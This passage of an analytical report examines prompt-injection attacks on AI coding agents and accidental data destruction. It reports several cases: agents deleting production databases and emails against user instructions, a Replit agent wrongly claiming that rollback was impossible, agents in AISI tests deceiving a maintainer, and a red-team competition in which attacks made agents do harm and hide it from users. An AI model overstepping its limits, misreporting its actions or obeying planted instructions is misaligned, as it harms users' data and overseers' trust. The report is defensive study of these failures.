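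This case and Eve's database case are the clearest demonstrations that planted text can lead an agent to destroy data, but they don't show how often it would work. In Eve's case, the most important safeguard, restricting the account's permissions, was missing before the attack began. The agent only needed to close tickets, but its account could delete production tables.

Other researchers used planted text to run their own code on a victim's machine. This is usually enough for an attacker to destroy data, because the code can delete anything the agent's account can delete. In June 2026, Muncaster's *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (2026) reported one such method from the company Tenet Security. In July, eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) covered a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, that used a clean-looking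 repository to steer Claude Code. The risks included a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker send commands to the victim's machine.

Checking code for danger can expose an agent to attack. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes text spread across the files of an open-source library that can lead an agent to run the attacker's program. The user only has to ask the agent to assess the library's code, as a cautious developer might before using it.

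Most demonstrations use the researchers' own systems, but in one, researchers got agents at large companies to run code. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* describes the attack, which used llms.txt, a file that offers guidance to AI systems. This is better evidence of exposure than a test with permissions the researchers chose, but it is still a demonstration because the researchers weren't trying to cause harm.

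Many other attacks aim to steal data. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, describes how hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, could lead a coding agent to retrieve sensitive data that the developer was allowed to see but the attacker wasn't. Retrieving the data is unauthorised, as in EchoLeak, but leaves it in place.

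### How many cases there are, and what may be missing

One of these cases caused confirmed damage, three were live attempts with no known damage, and eight were demonstrations. The table compares the four that involved real users.

| Case | Entry point | Permission used or sought | Act | Outcome | Discovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Q | Stolen repository token | The developer's files and AWS account | Delete files and cloud resources | Live attempt: no known damage | Security researchers; removed 27 hours after release |
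| Cline | Title of a GitHub issue | Shell commands and a shared cache, then a publishing token | Install OpenClaw on users' machines | Confirmed damage: unwanted software, nothing destroyed | StepSecurity found the release in 14 minutes; an investigator found the issue after three weeks |
| jqwik | Output of a trusted library | Write access to the project | Delete tests and code | Live attempt: no known damage | A user, after two days |
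| Downloads folder | Planted AGENTS.md file | Running commands on the customer's machine | Install malware | Live attempt: no known damage | Forever Security; time unknown |

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker steering an agent into destroying a victim's data. The count of live attempts would be higher if it included the deletion commands that researchers found on websites or the malicious tool server that Fogel described, but nobody has shown that an agent outside a test obeyed either. The number of demonstrations mostly reflects how much researchers publish.

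Under-reporting probably affects the count of real attacks most. The Amazon Q, Cline and jqwik cases all involved public code, so outsiders could reconstruct them. Even so, Zenity had to use a public archive to recover a deleted GitHub issue and a deleted release tag, and the script in the Cline attack led to a page that no longer existed. If an attacker made an agent delete files in a company's private storage, only the company might have the records, and it could decide not to publish them.

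Companies don't always act on reports promptly or publicise the flaws they fix. Cline took 39 days to address Khan's first report. According to Embrace The Red, AWS didn't assign a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability, when it fixed the flaw that let planted text run commands. Snyk notes that the jqwik instruction doesn't fit the CVE criteria well, because its maintainer intended it. A count of attacks based on CVEs would therefore miss some cases.

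A mass attack would be hard to hide. If the Amazon Q instruction had worked on even a small share of the extension's users, many developers would have lost files within days and looked for a common cause. Under-reporting is more likely to conceal attacks on one person or company, because there are no other victims with whom to compare what happened.

Some victims may not realise there was an attacker. Someone who finds a database table missing may see only that the agent deleted it with a valid command. Unless the log also keeps the text the agent read beforehand, the deletion looks the same as the agent's own mistake. Agents also delete data without any attacker involved, so a victim could reasonably blame the agent and stop investigating.

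## Destructive operations with no attacker

Agents have deleted databases, emails and project files when nobody seems to have been steering them. These accidents show how much an agent can destroy with its ordinary permissions. An attacker steering the same agent could have done at least as much damage. The logs of an accident can also look like those of a steered agent.

Most of the evidence comes from users who described the damage on social media. In two of the cases below, the company that ran the platform confirmed what had happened, but each of the others relies on one person's account.

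### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software community SaaStr, was building a web app on Replit, a platform with its own coding agent. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had spent nine days having the agent build a front end for a database of business contacts. He then told the agent to freeze the code, meaning it should make no more changes, and later found that it had erased the database.

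Lemkin posted screenshots of the agent's explanation, in which, SFist (2025) reports, it admitted to disregarding a directive to show all proposed changes before making them. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as saying it "panicked instead of thinking". A person might explain a lapse this way, but the explanation reveals very little about what led the model to run the command.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll back because it had destroyed all earlier versions. LatestLY reproduces a later post in which Lemkin wrote that the agent was wrong and the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually. Either way, a user who believed the agent might have given up on data that still existed.

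Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development, where programmers try out changes, had deleted data from production, the live system. Replit offered a refund and began automatically separating development and production databases. It also announced a planning-only mode, which suggests that Lemkin's freeze had been only an instruction in the agent's context, with nothing to enforce it.

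### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database with a single request that took about nine seconds. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane), published the next day, gives the founder's account. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database.

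Press reports made errors about the companies and the credential. The code editor Cursor and Railway are separate suppliers, and PocketOS was running Cursor's agent on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) called Cursor a Railway product, and *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) said that Anthropic operates Cursor. According to both first-hand accounts, the credential the agent found was a Railway API token, a string of characters that lets a program send commands to Railway. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) called it an AWS key.

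Crane describes the following sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it met a mismatch in credentials.
2. It chose to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway.
3. It went looking for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent the deletion request, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation.

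When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the volume was shared with production. It also wrote that it had broken its safety rules, and quoted one that prohibited destructive commands in the version-control program Git unless the user requested them. That rule didn't strictly cover the deletion, because deleting a Railway volume isn't a Git command. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot's own report. The token and the request are better supported because Railway confirmed both.

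Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how much PocketOS could have limited the token's access. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab listed narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project, but conceded that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token and that the easiest way to create one gave more access than the work required. The token the agent found covered everything in the account.

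Railway gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but the older API that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that API.

The deletion also removed the backups that PocketOS could see, because Railway kept them with the volume. The most recent other copy was three months old. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

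Railway restored the data from separate off-site backups it kept for disasters. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said publicly that this took 30 minutes once they were in contact, as Leib reports. They made contact about two days after the deletion, even though Crane had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

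### A researcher's mailbox, February 2026

Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, had been using OpenClaw to manage a test inbox. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that this had worked well for weeks. Yue then connected the agent to a real inbox and told it to confirm before acting, but it started deleting emails anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and "had to run" to the Mac mini that hosted it (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

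Yue said the agent had lost the instruction during compaction, when the surrounding program replaces a long context with a shorter one. AIChief reports that Yue also thought the agent might have returned to its earlier instructions from the test inbox. If compaction was the cause, a test inbox too small to trigger it would not have revealed the problem, however long the trial lasted. The setup lacked a confirmation step outside the model, which compaction couldn't have removed.

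The evidence for this case is Yue's own account and screenshots. AIChief notes that the news site TechCrunch could not independently verify what happened. Accounts differ on the damage. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. It isn't clear from these accounts whether Yue needed to recover anything, or was able to. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake".

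### Two deletions from July and September 2026

In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) retells a developer's Reddit post. The developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website and had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's production database. The agent had permission to run commands and to fix problems with the database structure on its own.

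The agent ran a command that compares versions of a database's structure. The tool uses a scratch database, which it empties and rebuilds from a stored history of changes. The agent gave it the address of the production database instead. The tool wiped all 22 tables, including users and reviews, and rebuilt the database from a history so old that it lacked two of them.

A few minutes later, the agent stopped and reported that the database was destroyed and that it was at fault. The developer restored most of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild part of the site. A person reviewing commands one by one could easily have approved this one, because its name suggests a comparison and the danger was in the address.

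In September, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. That is about 470 files a second, so even a user who was watching would have had little chance to save most of them. TechRadar reported the post in *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, but the case rests on the word of the developer, who has since deleted the post.

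### What the accidents have in common

The table compares the first four cases.

| Case | Access that made it possible | Missing barrier | Data recovered | Who vouches for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit | An agent in development could change the production database | Separation of the two databases | Yes | Lemkin, with Replit confirming the deletion |
| PocketOS | A token for the whole account, in an unrelated file | A delay or confirmation before deletion | Yes, after about two days | Crane and Railway |
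| OpenClaw mailbox | The user's real mailbox | A confirmation step outside the model | Unclear | Yue |
| Comparison website | A direct connection to the production database | A separate test database | Most of it | One Reddit user |

In three of the cases, the user had connected the agent to the data. PocketOS had only left the token where its agent could read it. In practice, an agent also has the permissions of any credential it can find, so a user who lists only the tools they have connected will underestimate what the agent can destroy.

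Confusion between test and production environments played a part in at least the PocketOS and website cases. Abdelwahab argues that a person knows "test" and "production" mean different things even when the programming interface treats them alike, whereas an agent often doesn't. People make this mistake too, but an agent can find a credential, choose a fix and carry it out before anybody has read what it plans to do.

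Three of the users had given instructions that should have prevented the damage: a freeze, a rule against guessing and a request to confirm. Crane concludes that such instructions are advisory and that enforcement has to come from the systems the agent connects to. The surviving copies support this, since Railway's off-site backups were out of the agent's reach and didn't depend on it following a rule.

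### Cyera's 188 cases

The largest collection of such incidents comes from the security company Cyera. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records dated from September 2023 to May 2026. Their sources included incident databases, the security press, safety research and discussion threads about software failures. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to filter and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They consider 344 of the resulting cases verified, and 188 of those involved direct harm to an organisation with no outside attacker.

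Halamish and Tokarev put 65 incidents under deletion and the destruction of code, mostly by coding agents. Other groups include 30 disruptions of services or physical systems, 23 cases of silently corrupted data and 19 of financial loss. The published categories add up to 218, which matches neither 344 nor 188. Some incidents may belong to more than one category, but they don't explain the difference.

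"Verified" also seems a loose standard. Several of their examples are GitHub complaints from single users, including one about an agent that deleted much of a Windows drive while running unattended for 40 minutes. Their account of PocketOS describes some recent data as permanently lost, but Crane and Railway had announced its recovery a month earlier. An error in such a famous case makes it harder to trust entries that fewer people have checked.

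Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. They attribute the rise to the spread of coding agents, which is plausible, although greater publicity would also produce more reports. Nobody can turn these counts into a rate without knowing how many tasks agents completed safely.

Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series promoting the launch of Agent Guardian, which Cyera sells, so the company has a commercial interest in the subject. The collection of incidents is good evidence that agents have caused many kinds of damage without a known attacker, but poor evidence of how often this happens.

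### Ten of 122 runs

In its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026, using seven models. In 10 of the runs (8.2%), an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet directed at real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
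| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. These cases show agents exceeding their authorised scope while pursuing legitimately assigned tasks, but AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so they were not destructive operations like those at Replit and PocketOS.

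The setting was unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and it hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people. Mistakes in some prompts also led agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge within its intended limits. AISI doesn't think these mistakes fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood they were acting on real people.

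The ten runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had created, and later agents found and used them. The 8.2% figure therefore describes only these runs and can't be used to estimate how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary work.

### Telling an accident from an attack

Suppose a company finds a deleted database and a log containing only the deletion command. The odds that someone steered the agent are then

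odds after seeing the log = odds before × P(log | steering) ÷ P(log | error).

A mistaken agent is probably about as likely to send that command as a steered one, so the log barely changes the odds that the agent was steered. Investigators need evidence that would be much more likely under steering than under error.

Zenity Labs' *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted* argues that a definite answer requires the entire trajectory, including the system prompt, the instructions that started the task, the tool calls and their results. To test for steering in particular, an investigator could take four steps:

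1. Recover everything the agent had in its context before the act, including tool descriptions, configuration files and saved memories as they stood at the time.
2. Look for text that could have made the act more likely, including false facts. A note describing a live volume as disposable would count.
3. Find out who wrote that text, when, and with what authority.
4. Repeat the task many times in a sandbox, with and without the text.

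The last step is to compare the trajectories τ(I, C + d) and τ(I, C). If the agent deleted the volume in 15 of 20 runs with the note and in 1 of 20 without it, the note probably contributed to the original deletion. If the rates were about the same, it probably had little effect. The comparison can't reveal the writer's intention, since a colleague's outdated note would have the same influence as an attacker's lie. The comparison may also be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model or nobody can reconstruct the original environment.

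There is little sign that anyone has made this kind of check in the PocketOS case. Crane asked the agent why it had acted, and Abdelwahab traced the token and the request, but neither describes a search for planted text. Zenity Labs states that there was no external attacker at PocketOS or in Yue's mailbox, but also concedes that it can't say for sure what triggered either agent, and the public evidence does not rule an attacker out. The same problem affects Cyera's 188 cases, because news stories and complaints rarely include everything an agent read.

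An agent's admission that it decided by itself to delete something doesn't rule out steering. Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model can mistake planted reasoning for its own, so a steered agent might make the same admission.

Error is still the more likely explanation for the cases above. An ordinary mistake, such as a wrong guess about a staging environment or a lost instruction, fits the known facts in each case, and nobody has reported suspicious text or claimed responsibility. But "no attacker" here means that no one has found one, and in most of these cases no one seems to have looked for one.

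AISI searched the transcripts of all 122 runs using automated tools and expert reviewers. This let it connect the behaviour of later agents to messages an earlier agent had left. A list of the later agents' final actions might not have revealed this outside influence.

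## How the harm stays out of the agent's report

A steered agent can finish with a message that gives no sign of the attack, as the assistant in the urgent-email example did.

Planted text that steers an agent's actions can also keep them out of its report, because the model writes its final message from the same context that led to its tool calls. An attacker can supply wording for the reply or tell the agent not to mention something. Even without such instructions, an agent that has mistaken a planted command for part of its task may describe the result as ordinary work.

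### A competition to cause harm and hide it

The urgent-email scenario comes from the largest public test of whether attackers can both cause harm and conceal it. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, organised the competition with the UK's AISI, its US counterpart CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), and laboratories including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

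In an earlier, larger challenge described by Gray Swan (2025), attackers made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times. But they didn't have to keep the harm out of the agent's answer.

Each scenario had an ordinary request from a user, a place for the attacker's text, and a harmful act the attacker had to bring about. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as mail or home controls, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. The table gives one example of each type.

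| Setting | What the user asked for | What the attacker wanted | What the user was meant to believe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool use | A five-star product review | A one-star review | The agent had posted five stars |
| Coding | A contribution to an open-source project | A test edited so that it always passes | The change made the test more stable |
| Computer use | One pack of coffee | A three-pack | The order was as requested |

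As in the email case, the harmful acts resembled the agent's assigned task. An agent asked to post a review has to call the review tool anyway, so only the number of stars is wrong. The researchers didn't vary how close the resemblance was, so the results don't show how much it helped.

### The two judges

The first judge was a program that checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful act. It compared the agent's tool calls with the target call, looked for a particular command or changed file, or checked whether the agent had clicked a particular button.

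The second judge was a language model that scored the agent's visible response from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7. It could read the tool calls and the message from the agent's last turn, but not the planted text or the agent's reasoning.

One of the criteria was concealment. In a scenario with a command planted in a Makefile (a file of steps for building software), the agent had to run the command without showing suspicion. It failed this criterion if it asked for confirmation first, or if it ran the command but remarked hesitantly that a comment in the file had suggested it.

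Some scenarios added a criterion that Dziemian and colleagues call false justification. For a destructive command, an agent scored highest if it enthusiastically presented the command as a clean-up that would make builds faster. A user who read that message would know that something had run but would misunderstand what it did.

Dziemian (2026) writes in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that an attack counted only if the agent performed the harmful act and hid it from the user. In 32 scenarios an attack had to satisfy both judges, but two scenarios used only the second judge, which assessed the agent's final message, and seven used only the first. Those seven seem to be exceptions to the rule, so some of the 8,648 successes may not have been concealed.

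### Success by model and setting

Attackers succeeded against every model. Their success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of about 19,600. The rates for the other models were 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Kimi K2. These rates exclude four scenarios from a pilot round. In the other 37 scenarios, attackers succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 and against Opus 4.5 in 13.

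Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, but participants didn't know which model they were attacking, because Gray Swan hid the names and shuffled them for each person. A model's success rate also wasn't clearly related to the number of people who attacked it.

Attacks succeeded most often in tool use (4.82%), followed by computer use (3.13%) and coding (2.51%). The order differed for some models. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 succeeded most often in computer use, at rates of 16.2% and 1.1% respectively.

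Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding scored lowest because they built those scenarios from real coding sessions, which may resemble the models' safety training data. In many of the tool-use scenarios, a language model made up the tool results. If realism explains the gap, the tool-use figure may be too high for agents in actual use.

More capable models weren't reliably safer. Across the 13 models, the attack success rate correlated only weakly with the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and the correlation was not statistically significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often on Gemini. Within the Claude family, the more capable models did resist attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than general capability.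 CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that more capable models were not uniformly more secure.

### Harm and concealment as separate chances

In a scenario with both judges, an attack succeeds if the agent does the harmful act and then gives an acceptable final answer. So

P(success) = P(harm) × P(clean answer | harm),

where the last term is the chance of a clean answer in runs where the agent has already done harm. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent did the harmful act in about 16% of attempts and passed the second judge in about 53% of those, which gives 0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 0.085, the 8.5% success rate. Over all scenarios the formula is only approximate, because nine of them used a single judge.

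Dziemian and colleagues give the success rate and the share of clean answers for the three Claude models. Rearranging the formula, we can divide the success rate by the share of clean answers to estimate roughly how often each model did harm.

| Model | Attack succeeded | Clean answer, given harm | Harm, clean or not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 53% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | about 3.1% |
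| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | about 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | about 2.1% |

By these estimates, Opus 4.5 did the harmful act about four times as often as the 0.5% rate at which attacks on it succeeded. In roughly three of every four harmful runs, its answer failed the second judge. The three Claude models differ less in how often they did harm than in how often attacks on them succeeded, and much of Opus 4.5's advantage over Haiku 4.5 came from what it wrote after the harmful act.

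A clue in the final answer is useful, but the user sees it only after the agent has acted. The user can still delete a wrong review, but may be unable to recover what a destructive command erased. A user also might not notice a problem when an agent fails the second judge, since the agent could fail for sounding slightly unsure or for running the command without giving a justification.

The share of clean answers may also be too high because participants chose which runs to submit for judging. They could read the agent's response first, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. They had little reason to submit a run in which the agent had openly described the attack. If the shares come from submitted runs, they overstate how often agents concealed harm, and the estimates of harm in the table are too low.

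A model that did harm less often could still be better at concealing it. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better overall than its Nova 1 Premier, but when it did do harm, it passed the second judge more often (37.8% against 33.2%). A developer could therefore make an agent less likely to obey planted text without making it more likely to report when it does.

### Which kinds of attack worked

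Dziemian and colleagues had a language model label the strategies in each attempt, then grouped the labels into 27 types. The table gives success rates for seven of them.

| Strategy | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Forging the agent's reasoning | 4.3% |
| Telling the agent not to think critically | 4.1% |
| Promising rewards or threatening penalties | 4.0% |
| Faking the markers that separate parts of the context | 4.0% |
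| Supplying the exact words of the reply | 3.9% |
| Ordering the agent to act silently | 3.0% |
| Appealing to emotion | 1.6% |

Forged reasoning ranked first even though most of the models ran with reasoning switched off. This may be because models mistake text for their own thought based on its style, as Ye and colleagues found, but Dziemian and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

The fifth and sixth rows compare two ways of concealing the harm. Attackers who wrote the agent's reply for it did better than those who ordered it to keep quiet, but by less than one percentage point. A model may detect an attack more easily from an order to hide something than from a suggested reply, which can pass for ordinary guidance. However, an average attempt combined four strategies, so the table can't isolate the effect of any one of them. Participants also tended to repeat the strategies they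 liked, so each strategy's results partly reflect the skill of the people who used it.

The choice of strategy seems to have mattered less than the choice of model. Most strategies had success rates between 3% and 4.3%, whereas rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The best strategies also mostly differed between tool use, coding and computer use.

One attack template, with small changes, succeeded in an unusually wide range of cases, covering 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. It presented everything the agent was reading as a simulation with its own control panel, so that the planted instructions looked like privileged settings. All 63 successful versions came from one participant. The 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of all activity, so the results reflect what a few dozen skilled attackers can do more than what a typical participant can.

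### Transfer from robust to weaker models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues retried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Sonnet 4.5. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4, all models in the middle, succeeded more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus 4.5, where they succeeded 1–5% of the time.

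Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models rely on simpler tricks. This is plausible, but the scenarios may explain part of the pattern. Attackers beat Opus 4.5 in only about a third of the scenarios, and those may have been the easiest ones for any model. Attacks from those scenarios would then work well across models, whatever weakness they exploited. The Qwen attacks came from a much wider range of scenarios, including many in which nobody beat Opus 4.5.

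Participants also reused attacks that had worked elsewhere, which would make attacks appear to transfer more easily. An attack didn't always work twice, even on the same model. On the Claude and GPT models, repeated attacks succeeded at least half the time.

Whatever the cause, an attacker who doesn't know which model a victim uses can develop an attack on the most robust model and expect it to work on many others. The attacker would need only ordinary access to the robust model and no access to the victim's agent.

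### Repeated attempts

An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An attack that succeeds 0.5% of the time, the rate for Opus 4.5, has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39).

This calculation is a useful warning, but real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for the same model on a separate Gray Swan benchmark with stronger attacks. The table compares these results with the formula's predictions for p = 0.047.

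| Attempts | Actual success | Predicted if independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The prediction is slightly too high for ten attempts and far too high for a hundred, probably because some targets are much easier than others. Attackers beat the easy targets early and make their remaining attempts on targets they almost never beat. When p varies between targets, the average of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ across them is never higher than the formula's value at the average p.

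All three results would fit if attackers had a 7.5% chance per attempt on 63% of the targets and no chance on the rest. A single attempt would then succeed 0.63 × 0.075 ≈ 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 34% of the time, and at least one of a hundred would succeed about 63% of the time. Other mixtures would fit too, so this doesn't prove that 37% of the targets were unbreakable. But the three figures couldn't all occur if the chance per attempt were the same for every target.

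Success rates in the competition also varied between scenarios. If attackers had spread their 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 evenly over the 37 scenarios, each would have received about 324. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, about seven scenarios (20%) would have had no successful attack. In fact, 24 had none. Attackers didn't spread their attempts evenly, which explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

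The 39% is therefore an average over very different risks. A hundred attempts may be nearly certain to succeed against some tasks and achieve nothing against others, and the user usually can't tell which kind of task they have. Assuming that attempts are independent can also understate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure may do better on later attempts.

Dziemian argues that even 0.5% is serious because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But the 0.5% is a share of attacks, not of inputs. Searches of Common Crawl found that planted instructions are rare on the open web, so an agent that reads a thousand ordinary pages doesn't face a thousand attacks. The argument is stronger for an inbox because an attacker can send it many messages, although each one makes it more likely that somebody will notice.

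### Conditions that helped or hindered the attackers

As in the email scenario, the attackers could see the conversation and knew the target act. They could also see which tools the agent had used, but not the full definitions of those tools. Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally protect their products, which an attacker outside the competition would have to get past.

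The competition also let the attacker write in only one place and gave the agent only one turn, though the agent could make several rounds of tool calls in that turn. These limits made attacks harder, and they meant the competition didn't test attacks that build up over a conversation or adapt to the agent's replies.

All the models except Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran without reasoning, to be fair to those that can't reason before answering. This was ten of the 13 models. In the later transfer test, attacks succeeded on Kimi K2 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to attack even with reasoning, so reasoning alone is not enough to prevent these attacks.

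Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are in a single turn, because the attackers knew so much. The bound holds only for attackers no better than the participants, and some later tests used stronger attackers.

### Models of late 2026

Newer models have replaced most of the models tested in the competition. Gray Swan has kept running rounds, and its current benchmark uses attacks from the first half of 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, gives results on 1,804 of these attacks in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan chose attacks that transferred well between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, gives results on 1,810 attacks from the same source.

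| Model | Broken within 15 attempts | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Attacks succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison. GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% matches Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in the competition, but Gemini's was for a single attempt. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 0.7% within ten. It was weakest in computer use, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% in coding and never in tool use.

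The two companies' figures aren't perfectly comparable. The sets of attacks differ slightly, and OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on. Anthropic left out its protections against prompt injection but kept classifiers that detect dangerous requests about subjects such as hacking. In 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, a classifier detected a problem and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

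Scores on this benchmark also go out of date. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reported in July that attackers beat Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Those rates rose to 0.4% and 4.8% on the September version, which had nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks. Anthropic had also begun to test with the replacement model switched on, so the new attacks may not account for the whole rise. But attackers' success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts also rose, from 20.0% to 27.0%, which Anthropic's change can't explain.

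The July figures for GPT-5.6 Sol also confirm that repeated attempts aren't independent. Single attempts succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 38%, nearly twice the actual 20.0%.

Astra looks even better in OpenAI's own tests, where it resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. These tests use GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training. The Gray Swan result is better evidence, because a model may do well against GPT-Red by having learned to resist that attacker in particular.

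### Attackers trained against the test

The benchmark reuses attacks written for other models. Anthropic also reports on an attacker called Shade, which Gray Swan trained against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then ran Shade against the new models on the same scenarios. In 2026 Gray Swan made a stronger version by training it for longer on more varied attacks. Each version made 200 attempts per scenario. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against models with reasoning switched on and no special protection against prompt injection.

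| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Scenarios the stronger version broke |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |

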